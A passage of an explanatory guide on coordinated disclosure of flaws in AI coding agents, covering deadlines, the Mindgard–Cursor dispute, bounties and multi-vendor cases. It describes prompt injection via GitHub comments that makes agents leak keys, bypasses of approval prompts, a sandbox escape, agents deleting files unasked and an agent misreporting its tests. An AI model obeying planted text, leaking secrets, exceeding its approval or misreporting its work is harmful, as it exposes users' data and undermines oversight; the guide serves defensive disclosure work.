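Some maintainers would prefer no embargo at all. The volunteer who maintains libxml2, a widely used component for reading data files, announced in 2025 that he would make every security report public immediately and give it no priority over other bugs. He complained that private disclosure mostly benefits large companies while he does the unpaid work, according to OSnews' *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports, citing unsustainable burden*. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a message in which Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find anything an AI had found, and to give up on secrecy for such flaws.

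The desktop project GNOME took a middle course and cut its deadline from 90 days to 30, starting in August 2026. It made the change because most maintainers who fixed a flaw under embargo did so within the first 30 days (Coopersmith, 2026, *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*).

### Anthropic's record with its own deadline

A deadline puts pressure on vendors only if they believe the finder will keep to it. Anthropic publishes enough about its reports for outsiders to check whether it keeps to its deadlines. Its dashboard shows that it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports (71%), and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 (12%).

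The 12% includes many reports that had not yet reached the 90-day deadline, so it overstates how many projects were late. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May give a better test, because by 2 November all of them had been reported at least 164 days earlier. Even if all 629 known patches were for these flaws, the other 967 (61%) still had no known patch after more than five months.

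The number of dangerous flaws that maintainers ignored is probably lower than 967. Anthropic may not hear about every fix, and it sent 1,129 of the 1,596 reports without an independent check, at the maintainers' request. Some will have been false alarms, duplicates or bugs that the maintainers saw no need to fix. Several maintainers had also told Anthropic that they couldn't keep up, and some asked it to report more slowly. Even so, a great many flaws must have passed the 90-day mark without a patch.

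Anthropic was slow to publish them. In June, Garrity found 10 past the deadline and still secret, with another 168 due within a month. Three months later, he reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the public ledger had received only two bulk updates. It listed 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in criticizing other people's data, but anyone can compare the two numbers.

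When Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines in November, it also gave maintainers 30 more days for high- and critical-severity flaws that had already passed the old deadline. According to *AI 找漏洞太快*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, from 1 January 2027 Anthropic will publish any of these that are still unfixed. Giving overloaded volunteers more time is humane, but vendors also learn that the date may move, which makes the next deadline less effective.

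Garrity's figures also show why a deadline based on severity causes trouble. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so about two in five of these flaws would move from the 30-day deadline to the 45-day one.

A deadline also doesn't prevent delay by the finder, since it starts only when the vendor receives the report. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 of them had gone to maintainers. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Someone who has confirmed a flaw in a coding tool should report it promptly and polish the write-up later, before publishing it.

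### Deadlines for behavioural failures

Project Zero and Anthropic designed their disclosure deadlines for vulnerabilities. An embargo of the same length can do harm when the failure is an agent deleting files during ordinary work. Suppose Tool T empties the wrong folder in one of every 100,000 sessions, and its users run 200,000 sessions a day. Two people a day would lose files, or 180 over a 90-day embargo, and some of them would have made a backup if they had known about the failure.

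The nearest precedent is the seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities under active attack. Google and Anthropic both shorten the wait in that case because people are being harmed while the vendor works on a fix. An accident that keeps happening also harms people during the wait, but the vendor still needs a chance to reply before publication.

The finder can reasonably give the vendor five working days for a first answer, as in RFPolicy, and another five to check a draft and suggest corrections. No study has tested these periods. They are long enough for the vendor to correct factual errors but often too short for a fix, so the finder shouldn't present them as a deadline for fixing the problem. If the vendor is actively investigating and asks for another week, agreeing will usually improve the account.

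When a failure might also be a vulnerability, the finder can set two dates. If the finder reported the Tool T failure on Monday 16 November 2026, the vendor's first reply would be due by 23 November. On 30 November the finder could publish a general warning that version 4.2 may delete files outside the project without asking, and advise users to keep backups. The warning would leave out the finder's suspicion that someone could use the project's settings to choose which folder is affected.

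That suspicion needs a proper embargo until the vendor has investigated. A 30-day embargo would end on 16 December 2026 and a 90-day embargo on 14 February 2027. Thirty days could be enough, because version 4.1 asked for approval correctly and the vendor may only have to restore that behavior. But large vendors can take longer than that just to reach a decision. OpenAI took 48 days to rule the Codex sandbox escape out of scope. The finder could therefore offer a 14-day extension in return for a release date, as Anthropic does. If the report went through a bounty with a confidentiality rule, publishing on either date needs the vendor's permission.

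When to publish also depends on what the vendor has to change. If the fault is in a hosted service, the finder has no reason to wait another 30 days, because users don't have to install the fix. The finder does need the vendor to tell them when the change went live, and can publish after rerunning the test.

For installed software, the best time to publish an account of a behavioural failure is the day the fix is released, because the account gives users a reason to install it. If an attacker could use the flaw, a short delay before publishing the details gives automatic updates time to arrive, though skilled attackers may already have learned of the flaw from the patch. The wait can be longer if the faulty component comes from another company. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in the finished product the "upstream patch gap".

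Deadlines are hardest to set for flaws in models, because the vendor may have to retrain the model and the new version may only fail less often. The flaw may never be completely fixed. Project Zero had trouble agreeing with vendors on what counts as a fix even for ordinary software, so it chose to publish on a set date and describe how far users are protected. This approach suits models well. The finder can ask the vendor to add some protection by that date, such as an approval prompt in the harness or a warning in the documentation, and then publish the failure rates before and after the change. If the agent deleted the wrong files in 15 of 20 runs before the change and in 3 of 60 afterwards, users need to know that the tool has improved and that they should still keep backups.

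## When the vendor is silent or disagrees

A deadline sets the day the finder will publish, but it helps less in the weeks before, when the vendor may not answer emails or may say there is nothing to fix. Mindgard ran into both problems during its seven-month dispute with Cursor, and both companies have published their accounts.

### Mindgard's seven months

On Windows, opening a project in Cursor could immediately run a program that an attacker had placed in the project. Mindgard reported this to Cursor's security email address on 15 December 2025, and asked three days later whether the report had arrived. Cursor had promised an answer within five business days, but none had come by 22 December. On 13 January 2026, Mindgard asked on LinkedIn for a contact at the company. Someone mentioned Cursor's head of security in the comments, who replied to the original email two days later. An automatic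 invitation to Cursor's private bounty programme on HackerOne had failed.

Mindgard accepted a manual invitation and refiled the report that day. The next day, triage closed it as out of scope and "informative", HackerOne's label for a report that calls for no action. Mindgard objected, HackerOne reproduced the flaw, and the report was reopened the same day. HackerOne confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details.

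After that, Mindgard heard nothing from Cursor. It asked for updates on 16 February, 3 March and 1 April, and wrote to the head of security on 17 March. HackerOne said it had contacted Cursor, and later said it had no update. On 1 June, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish. It released the full details on 14 July, 211 days after its first email.

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems and its post promotes such testing, so it stood to gain from the publicity. But Cursor did not dispute the dates in its public statement, and The Hacker News checked some of the other claims. It found that none of Cursor's 33 published security advisories covered the flaw. It also found that Mindgard had last tested the flaw on 30 April, in version 3.2.16, although the current release by publication day was 3.11. Mindgard's post gives two counts of the versions Cursor had released in the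 meantime, "more than 70" and "197+", without explaining the difference. A finder accusing a vendor of neglect should rerun the test in the newest version the day before publishing.

Cursor was handling other people's reports during those months. On 13 February, three days before one of Mindgard's unanswered requests, it published an advisory for a flaw that the security company Novee had found. The pseudonymous researcher danusminimus writes in *The Agent Security Paradox* that they reported a different flaw in August 2025. Cursor told them in September that it considered the flaw systemic and had two projects under way, and it released a fix in January. The wait was about five months, but Cursor explained it. Cursor could evidently handle a report, so either it had mislaid Mindgard's or someone there had already decided against acting on it and not said so.

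### Cursor's answer and Mindgard's reply

Cursor's statement of 15 July suggests that it had made a decision without announcing it. Cursor said that it had reviewed the report and found it out of scope for the bounty. It argued that customers choose which projects, prompts and tools they bring into their environment, and so share responsibility for what those contain. It also said that the flaw affected only Windows users who opened a folder that already held the attacker's file, and that customers who expected to open malicious projects could switch on Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor admitted that "we did not close the loop with the researcher in a timely manner".

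Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that responsibility can be shared only if the software shows users the decision it expects them to make. Developers open unfamiliar projects every day to read them, and Cursor gave no sign that opening one might run something. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people use Cursor for. The makers of other developer tools had already treated the same weakness as a vulnerability and fixed it.

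Mindgard's argument is stronger. Cursor's preconditions limit the risk, but a stranger's project is where an attacker's file would be, and under the CVE Program's rules, insecure defaults should normally count as vulnerabilities. Cursor did not publicly demonstrate that Workspace Trust stops this flaw, and Mindgard did not report testing whether it does. Anyone who finds a flaw like this should test the vendor's most obvious defence before reporting the flaw, because the vendor will probably bring that defence up.

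Mindgard also argued more generally that the scope of a bounty and the safety of customers are separate questions. Cursor could reasonably refuse to pay for this class of flaw and still fix it, which it eventually seems to have done.

### Whether and when a fix came

Cursor's July statement did not mention a fix. But a customer on Cursor's forum wrote that press reports had quoted a spokesperson saying the company had addressed the flaw on 13 July. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also described a silent patch just before Mindgard published. Cursor did not confirm the fix on its own site until August, when it added a note telling users to install version 3.13.25 or later. It has not said which release first contained the change.

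The customer's thread, *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, shows the problem this vagueness caused. The customer's security team had paused the use of Cursor when the flaw was reported in the news, and wanted a statement from the vendor before allowing it again. A test at the customer's company suggested that the flaw was gone, but Cursor's statement seemed to mean that Workspace Trust was the remedy and nothing else had changed. Cursor later confirmed in the thread that it had changed the underlying behaviour, and promised to work on how it communicates such issues.

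Cursor has shown some improvement since. When it found a malicious extension in its marketplace on 29 October, it published a *Security notice* the same day and said it would contact the affected users, at most 5,000 people. But an attack in progress is easier to recognise as urgent than a disputed report, so this doesn't show how Cursor would treat another report like Mindgard's.

If 13 July is the right date, Cursor fixed the flaw a day before publication, so the published details cannot have caused the fix. The approaching publication might have, but Mindgard's timeline lists a notice to HackerOne in June and none to Cursor, so it isn't clear that Cursor knew about the planned publication.

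Mindgard also asked in its post whether SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor had made user safety a lower priority. The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* dates the purchase to June, when Mindgard had already been waiting for months. Acquisition talks may have begun earlier, but the timeline can't show why Cursor was silent, and a finder is safer leaving out such guesses.

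### An order of escalation

Mindgard tried most of the available steps, some of them late. The table lists these steps, starting with those that take the least effort and ending with those that are hardest to reverse. The timings are suggestions, and no study has tested them.

| Step | When to take it | What it costs | When to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel | The promised reply time has passed | An hour or so | A named person is already answering |
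| Appeal of triage | The day triage rejects the report | An evening spent on a better demonstration | The vendor is fixing the flaw and refuses only to pay |
| Platform mediation | After two unanswered requests | Weeks of waiting | The report did not go through a platform |
| Coordinator | After about a month without progress | More people to brief, who may decline the case | No attacker could use the flaw, or the terms forbid telling third parties |
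| Dated notice | In the first report if the terms allow it, otherwise now | Possibly the reward and the safe harbour | A non-disclosure agreement applies |
| Limited notice to users | On the announced date, or sooner if people are being harmed | A hint to attackers | Any useful warning would give the flaw away |
| Full details | When a limited notice has not been enough | A description that attackers can use | Users can protect themselves without the details |

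The *second channel* is worth trying early because the vendor's silence may have a trivial cause. Mindgard waited 29 days before posting on LinkedIn and got an answer 48 hours later. In such a post, the reporter should ask for a security contact and say nothing about the flaw. The reporter can also try support staff, a sales representative or the vendor's public forum.

An *appeal* works best if it adds something, such as a shorter demonstration or the sentence in the documentation that the tool violated. There is often room to argue. Piao and colleagues found that 115 of the 264 AI companies they studied (44%) accepted vulnerability reports but did not mention AI in their policies, so triagers there have no written rule for rejecting an AI flaw. The finder should also ask the vendor two separate questions: whether the report qualifies for a reward, and whether the vendor will change the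 behaviour. Mindgard got a ruling on scope in January but no answer about a fix until after it had published.

*Platform mediation* means asking HackerOne or Bugcrowd to intervene. HackerOne helped Mindgard by reproducing the flaw and confirming that Cursor had received the report, but it could not make Cursor reply. Vendors are the platforms' paying customers, so a finder should not expect a platform to press them very hard. Mindgard spent more than four months in this stage, from late January to June. Two weeks after the second unanswered request seems long enough to wait.

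Mindgard's timeline doesn't mention contacting a *coordinator* such as CERT/CC. Doing so might have helped, since a vendor may find CERT/CC harder to ignore than a small firm. But CERT/CC might have declined the case, and telling it could have breached the default confidentiality of Cursor's private programme. A finder in that position can ask the vendor for written permission to involve a coordinator, which sometimes gets a reply when a request for an update did not.

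A *dated notice* would have helped Mindgard most. According to its timeline, it first announced a plan to publish on day 168. If its first email had set a 90-day deadline, the date would have been 15 March, four months before the actual publication. The notice should go straight to the vendor as well as to any platform, and it should not make demands. In the invented case of Tool T, which the finder reported on 16 November 2026, it might read:

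> I reported a flaw in Tool T 4.2 on 16 November and asked for an update on 23 and 30 November. I have not received a reply. I plan to publish the technical details on 16 December. I will repeat my tests on the current version the day before, and I would be glad to correct any errors you point out in the attached draft. My plan does not depend on a reward or on whether the report is in scope.

A *limited notice* gives users instructions for protecting themselves without showing attackers where to look. Mindgard's post advised users to open untrusted projects only in a disposable virtual machine until Cursor released a patch. Mindgard could have published that advice alone in the spring, if its contract allowed it. Instead, it said nothing publicly until it released the full details, which it called "the nuclear option of vulnerability disclosure". However, security teams may disregard a limited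 notice because it lacks evidence, and someone with an AI model may use the hint to find the flaw.

*Full details* let customers check their own machines and let other researchers confirm the claim, but they also show attackers how to exploit the flaw. This flaw was so simple to exploit that almost any accurate description would have revealed the method. That weakens the case for a limited notice, but it also made publishing before a fix more dangerous. As far as Mindgard knew in July, the flaw was still open.

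If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should instead contact the vendor and a coordinator on the same day and work to the seven-day deadlines that Google and Anthropic use. A coordinator is unlikely to take a purely behavioural failure, such as an agent that misreports its tests, so the finder can usually go from the second channel to a dated notice and then a warning.

### Getting a CVE number without the vendor

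The flaw entered the CVE catalogue despite Cursor's refusal. Organisations other than the vendor can assign a CVE number, and they do not need the vendor to agree that the flaw is real, serious or in scope for a bounty. One of them, VulnCheck, reserved CVE-2026-63093 on 15 July, the day after Mindgard published and the same day Cursor called the report out of scope.

VulnCheck published the catalogue entry, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (2026), on 17 July. It credits Mindgard and rates the remote code execution (RCE) flaw 8.7 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Within an hour, the US agency CISA added its assessment that a public demonstration existed and that a successful attack would have total technical impact. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw the same day in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026). Security teams therefore had an official number for tracking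 the flaw about a month before Cursor confirmed a fix on its site.

An entry written without the vendor depends entirely on the finder's evidence. This one lists a single affected version, 3.2.16, because Mindgard had tested nothing newer. As of its 28 July update, it listed no fixed version. A scanner might flag only 3.2.16 or keep flagging Cursor after the customer has installed the fix, depending on which field it reads. A finder who expects to need a number this way should test the oldest and newest versions available and send both results.

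The finder should check the programme's terms before requesting a number, because requesting one discloses the flaw to a third party. Requesting a number will rarely help with a behavioural failure, however badly the vendor behaved.

### Bounties paid without an advisory

Sometimes a vendor confirms a flaw and pays for the report but doesn't tell users. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, found that text planted in GitHub comments and titles could take over three AI agents and make them reveal passwords and access keys. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic paid $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

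The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, asked whether the method could steal more sensitive credentials, and raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 after learning that it could. It paid in November, and it also added to the security advice in its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report it received as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March.

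This matters because these agents run inside a project's automated workflow, and many projects stay on one version of a tool until somebody has a reason to change it, such as an advisory. Without a CVE number, a vulnerability scanner has nothing to match. The people running the old version may then never learn that a better one exists, while a skilled attacker can still find the flaw by reading the patch.

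Prompt injection is hard for vendors to write advisories about, because an ordinary advisory tells users which version is safe, and there may not be one. GitHub called its problem a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions for the model and Anthropic had blocked one tool, but that neither had reduced its agent's overall access. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle, though he had not tried a full bypass after the change. An honest advisory would have had to say that the risk was lower but still present. That is awkward to publish, but users can act on it, for example by not giving the agent access to passwords.

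The size of a reward is a poor guide to how seriously the vendor takes a flaw. In January 2026 the researcher RyotaK reported a way to hijack Anthropic's Claude Code workflow on GitHub. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, Anthropic fixed the central weakness within four days, strengthened the tool further through the spring, and paid $4,800. It rated those flaws 7.8, below Guan's 9.4, but paid 48 times the $100 that Guan received. Anthropic may have seen Guan's report as one that leads to a change in the documentation, for which its later rules also offer $100.

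*Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a flaw that let a project run commands before the user had agreed to trust it. Cursor fixed it in three days, then closed the report as informative, declining to treat the problem as a flaw. A finder whose report ends this way has no acknowledgement that the flaw existed, and should keep a copy of the vulnerable version and the test results from before and after the fix.

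When replying to a vendor's offer of a reward, the finder can ask which versions are affected, which one contains the fix, and where the vendor will announce it. If the vendor doesn't plan to announce it, the finder can ask permission to do so, and seek a CVE number from another organisation if the terms allow.

### Repeated fixes that leave the design alone

A vendor may also fix every flaw reported to it and still leave the underlying problem in place. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, argues this in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. He reported several ways to extract secrets from Anthropic's Claude Code workflow for GitHub. Each time, Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid, and he learned from the patch where to look next. His attacks became harder to detect, and the last one got past all the earlier fixes.

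Meged places the fault in the harness. One part of it approves a command because the command looks harmless, and a later part publishes the output by default. Each step is reasonable alone, but together they can leak a password. To fix the design, the vendor would have to make the harness check again when it uses the result, because the consequences are clearer then. A patch that only blocks one more command leaves both steps unchanged.

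Meged partly blames how bounties work for this. A programme that pays for each bypass treats each one as closed, which sends a "perverse signal" that the exposure has gone when it hasn't. He contrasts this with Google, which described a related change to Gemini CLI as an update to its trust model and published an advisory with the maximum severity of 10. He also says that Anthropic treated Novee well, that it was right to pay, and that the fixes were not lazy. Novee builds AI agents for security testing, so it has a commercial interest in saying that these weaknesses keep coming back, but it was paid for every round and had little reason to complain about the payments.

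Vendors are often right to ship a narrow patch first, because it protects users this week, while a redesign may take months and break workflows that customers depend on. It becomes a problem if the vendor makes no further changes. Anthropic does seem willing to make broader changes in at least one area. In May it announced a general fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's approval prompt, and this is closer to what Meged wants.

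Anthropic's rule of one reward per underlying cause is fair, but it gives a finder a financial reason to report bypasses one at a time and keep quiet about what connects them. After the second bypass, a finder who mainly wants the problem solved should instead write a single report that explains the shared assumption, lists every bypass that depends on it, and asks the vendor what will stop the next one. If the vendor responds with another patch for one command, a published account should say that the vendor fixed the reported cases but didn't change the design.

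### The load on vendors

Vendors have a valid excuse for some of this silence, because AI has made flaws much easier to find and reports much easier to write. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes how three companies responded within one week in 2026. Apple capped how many bugs one researcher can submit, Google changed its rewards, and Microsoft announced that it had paid a record of more than $20 million to 562 researchers over its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 researchers the year before.

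Judging by Microsoft's figures, weak AI-written reports seem to be only part of the load. Microsoft paid 63% more researchers, presumably for reporting valid flaws. A valid report takes more work than a bad one because somebody has to fix the flaw as well as read the report. Mindgard itself asked whether overloaded bounty programmes could explain Cursor's behaviour.

Overload is a good explanation for a slow reply in the first few weeks. It explains much less once the platform has reproduced the flaw and the vendor has reached a decision, because telling the finder takes one email. Overload is mostly a reason for the finder to keep each message short and put the version, the effect and the one question that needs an answer in the first few lines.

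## Reporting one flaw to several vendors

Before choosing a publication date, a finder should run the same test on a few competing tools, because coding agents often share flaws. In 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk tried several attacks on AI code editors, and some of them worked on every editor he tested. When a flaw affects several tools, the finder has several vendors to notify, and a patch or announcement from any one of them can show attackers how to target the other vendors' customers.

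### Why coding tools share flaws

Marzouk's project, IDEsaster, collected more than 30 vulnerabilities. Text planted in a project could lead the agent to leak data or run code through the editor's ordinary features. A feature that is harmless when a person operates it can become dangerous once an agent can use it without asking, but Marzouk told The Hacker News (2025) that the makers of these editors treat existing features as safe "because they've been there for years". Cursor and Windsurf both derive from Microsoft's VS Code, so a risky feature in VS Code can appear in all three.

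Tools also share components and protocols. In August 2026 Pillar Security reported a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The flaw arose while the agent was logging in to an outside service through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026), the crucial part of the fix was updating a component that OpenCode relied on. Another tool that uses the old component in the same way could have the same flaw.

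Vendors can also make the same mistake independently. In February 2026, the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw called GhostApproval in six coding tools. A project could make a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer look like one of the project's own files, so the agent could change the sensitive file when the user thought they were approving a change to the project. Wiz's *GhostApproval* explains that the trick dates from the early days of Unix. Wiz tried it on one tool out of curiosity, was surprised that it worked, and then tested the others.

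Plugin4Shell is a similar case. A plugin marketplace can tie a plugin to one reviewed version of its code. In May 2026 the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested that version but never checked that they had received it, so whoever controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* calls this a single mistake that every major lab made. AIR sells protection against bad plugins and points out that its own customers were safe, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its main finding.

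The Novee researchers who attacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex warned that the three vendors had shipped similar default configurations, so companies using those defaults in automated workflows could inherit the same exposure, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies which found that every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection.

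Whom to tell depends on why several products share the flaw. If the fault is in a shared component, its maintainers can write one repair, though each product still has to ship it. When a flaw in OpenJDK, which runs most Java applications, became public in November, the maintainers published a fix and each company that distributes Java released it on its own schedule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps*. Plugin4Shell had no central repair. A marketplace can block some forms of the attack, but AIR explains that the agent itself selects which code to install, so only the agent's vendor can fix the flaw. The finder of such a flaw has to report it to every vendor.

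### How one vendor's fix can expose the others

Suppose three tools share a vulnerability and one vendor releases a patch. Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw and try it on the other two tools, whose users have no patch to install. But if the vendors all wait for the slowest one, users of all three tools stay exposed to anyone who has found the flaw independently.

The wording of one vendor's release notes can affect the risk to users of other vendors' products. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared what Anthropic and OpenAI told their users. OpenAI's changelog for Codex 0.146.0 named the check it had added, which would have given an attacker a good idea of what to try on other agents. AIR had confirmed that fix by 12 August, 36 days before it published. None of the nine items in Anthropic's notes for Claude Code 2.1.179, dated 16 June, mentioned the flaw. That revealed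 less to attackers, but customers who rely on the notes to decide when to update had no reason to hurry. A finder could suggest that each vendor say the fix is important without describing the flaw, for example, "This release contains an important security fix; details will follow in September."

The leak of October's two PHP flaws, known as PHP2Shell, showed how an embargo shared among several security organisations can break down. Amazon Web Services saw attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the planned release of the fixes. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports that a few hours before the release, the chief executive of the security company Chainguard published software packages that already contained the fixes. Security people blamed him for the millions of attempts that followed, very few of which succeeded. The blame seems too harsh, because the attempts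 had begun earlier and the surge came in the hours after the official patch, which would have revealed the flaws anyway.

A vendor can reveal a flaw without releasing a patch. Fastly, an internet company, complains in *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* that another provider began blocking PHP2Shell attacks across its network before the agreed date. Attackers can probe such a block, see which requests still get through, and infer what it detects. Fastly competes with the provider it criticises, but its argument is sound. It also applies to coding tools, because users can see when a tool starts asking permission for something it used to do silently.

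Each extra vendor also adds a chance of a leak. If each one independently had a 5% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with six vendors (1 − 0.95^6) and about 46% with twelve. The 5% is invented and real leaks are not independent, but the risk grows with the number of people who know.

Even if nobody leaks the flaw, another finder may publish it first. In May 2026, while Wiz was still waiting for vendors to fix GhostApproval, Adversa AI published the same pattern in six coding agents under the name SymJack, so the last two months of Wiz's embargo protected users much less than the first three. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and a third team, Cato AI Labs.

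### Three cases compared

The table shows how the vendors had responded by the time each finder published, except where it gives a later date.

| | IDEsaster | GhostApproval | Plugin4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | During the six months before publication | 12 February to 5 March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Published | December 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| Products | More than 10, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev, Zed.dev, Roo Code, Junie, Cline and Claude Code | Amazon Q Developer, Augment, Claude Code, Cursor, Google Antigravity, Windsurf | Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI |
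| Fixes | Varied by product; Anthropic added a security warning for Claude Code | Amazon, Cursor, Google | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Refusals and missing fixes | Varied by product | Anthropic rejected the report, though later versions warn users; no fix from Augment or Windsurf | No fix from Microsoft; Google is retiring Gemini CLI |
| CVE numbers | 24 | 2, with Google's pending | None by 18 September |

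GhostApproval has the most detailed public timeline, but its date for Cursor's fix may be wrong. Wiz says that Cursor released the fix on 5 June, in version 3.0, but Mindgard had already tested version 3.2.16 on 30 April in its separate dispute with Cursor. If both are right about the version numbers, the fix reached users at least five weeks before Cursor published the CVE entry, and attackers could have studied it while Google's and Amazon's products were still vulnerable.

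### One date or several

A single publication date for every product is usually best when the flaws are nearly identical. All the vendors' customers then learn of the flaws at the same time, and no vendor has to worry that a rival will announce first. The finder should send all the reports on the same day if possible, so that the vendors have equal time. Wiz spread its reports over three weeks because it was still testing, so Amazon, the last vendor to hear, had 21 fewer days than Augment.

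The publication date should depend on the vendors that are making progress. In the GhostApproval case, Amazon took 83 days from report to fix and Google took 85, so a 30-day deadline would have exposed the customers of two cooperating vendors. All three vendors that fixed the flaw had done so by 5 June, but Wiz waited another 33 days before publishing. During that time, Windsurf's maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report for the first time, but neither Windsurf nor Augment announced a fix. The extra wait mainly gave customers of the three vendors that had fixed the flaw time to update.

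By 12 August, AIR was waiting only for Microsoft's answer. It had confirmed fixes from two vendors, and Google had said on 4 August that it would not patch Gemini CLI. AIR published five weeks later without a fix from Microsoft. A finder does not need to wait for a vendor that has refused to make a change, and can publish when the others are ready.

Separate publication dates make sense when the flaws are related but work differently. In research published in October, Forever Security found flaws in the browsers built into five coding products. Cursor's browser ran an attacker's code, GitHub Copilot's displayed a false web address, and those in Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop let one local file read the rest of the disk. Describing the false-address flaw would do little to help an attacker read files, so the finder could publish it separately once GitHub had fixed it. The three file-reading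 flaws are similar enough to need a common date.

Most of this problem disappears when an attacker can't use the behavioural failure, because a warning about one agent doesn't help anyone attack users of the others. The finder can publish each warning as soon as that agent's vendor has had a chance to reply.

### What to tell each vendor about the others

Vendors that know who else has the flaw can agree on a release date and compare repairs. This could have helped with Plugin4Shell, since the repair is a single extra check (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). But telling a company that a rival's product is vulnerable invites it to test that product, or to advertise its own as the safe alternative. Bounty terms such as Microsoft's may also forbid the finder from telling third parties.

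A good compromise is to give every vendor the number of affected vendors and the planned date, and to reveal names only to vendors that agree to it. Each report needs to describe only the recipient's own product. If the finder in the invented case discovered that Tools U and V also empty folders outside the project without asking, and that someone who edits a project's settings can choose the folder, the message to each vendor might include:

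> I am reporting this flaw to three vendors today, and I plan to publish one account covering all three products on 14 February 2027. I have not told any vendor who the others are. May I tell the other two that your product is affected, if they let me tell you about theirs? Please let me know before you release a fix, and keep the release note general until 14 February.

Vendors will sometimes guess which other vendors received the report, because few coding agents are popular. Security teams often mark such messages using the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for who may know what and when. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* dates the protocol to 1999 and acknowledges that it is not legally binding. The protocol works only because the people in an embargo accept that they will sometimes know things they can't yet say. A finder should therefore assume that anything sent to several vendors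 may leak, and have a short public warning ready in case it does.

### When to bring in a coordinator

When a flaw affects several vendors, it is worth asking a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help at the start, though with a single vendor a coordinator is mainly useful after private contact has failed. A coordinator may have working contacts at companies that ignore strangers, and vendors may be more willing to discuss their products with a neutral body than with a security company that could sell to their rivals. No coordinator appears in Wiz's timeline. Windsurf's maker took 113 days to acknowledge the report, and a second way to reach the company might have shortened that.

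A finder with two or three responsive vendors can probably manage alone. A coordinator is much more valuable when there are more vendors, when the finder can't identify who uses the faulty component, or when the vendors need to agree on a common repair. It is best to ask for a coordinator's help before accepting any bounty terms, and to set a disclosure date that doesn't depend on that help.

### A vulnerability to one vendor, intended design to another

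The day after Wiz reported GhostApproval, Anthropic replied that it was outside Claude Code's *threat model*, the set of attacks that a vendor intends its product to withstand. Anthropic considered the outcome the user's responsibility because the user had confirmed at the start of the session that they trusted the folder, and had then approved the edit.

Wiz answered that people can consent only to what they know about. In its test, Claude had identified the sensitive file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt named only the harmless one. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated much the same behaviour as a vulnerability. Wiz's argument is more convincing. Trusting a folder may reasonably mean accepting the risk of what is inside it, but an approval prompt that names the wrong file can't help the user decide. Wiz overstates its support, though, when it says a majority of the vendors chose to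 fix the flaw, since only three of the six had. Wiz also belongs to Google, one of the three, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions.

It is unclear when Anthropic changed the behaviour. Wiz found that versions from 2.1.173 on warn users before writing to sensitive files in this way. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic replied that the warning had shipped as routine hardening in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. The warning may not have covered Wiz's test, or one of the companies may have a version number wrong. A finder can avoid this confusion by sending the vendor a draft a week or two before publication and asking which version contains each change.

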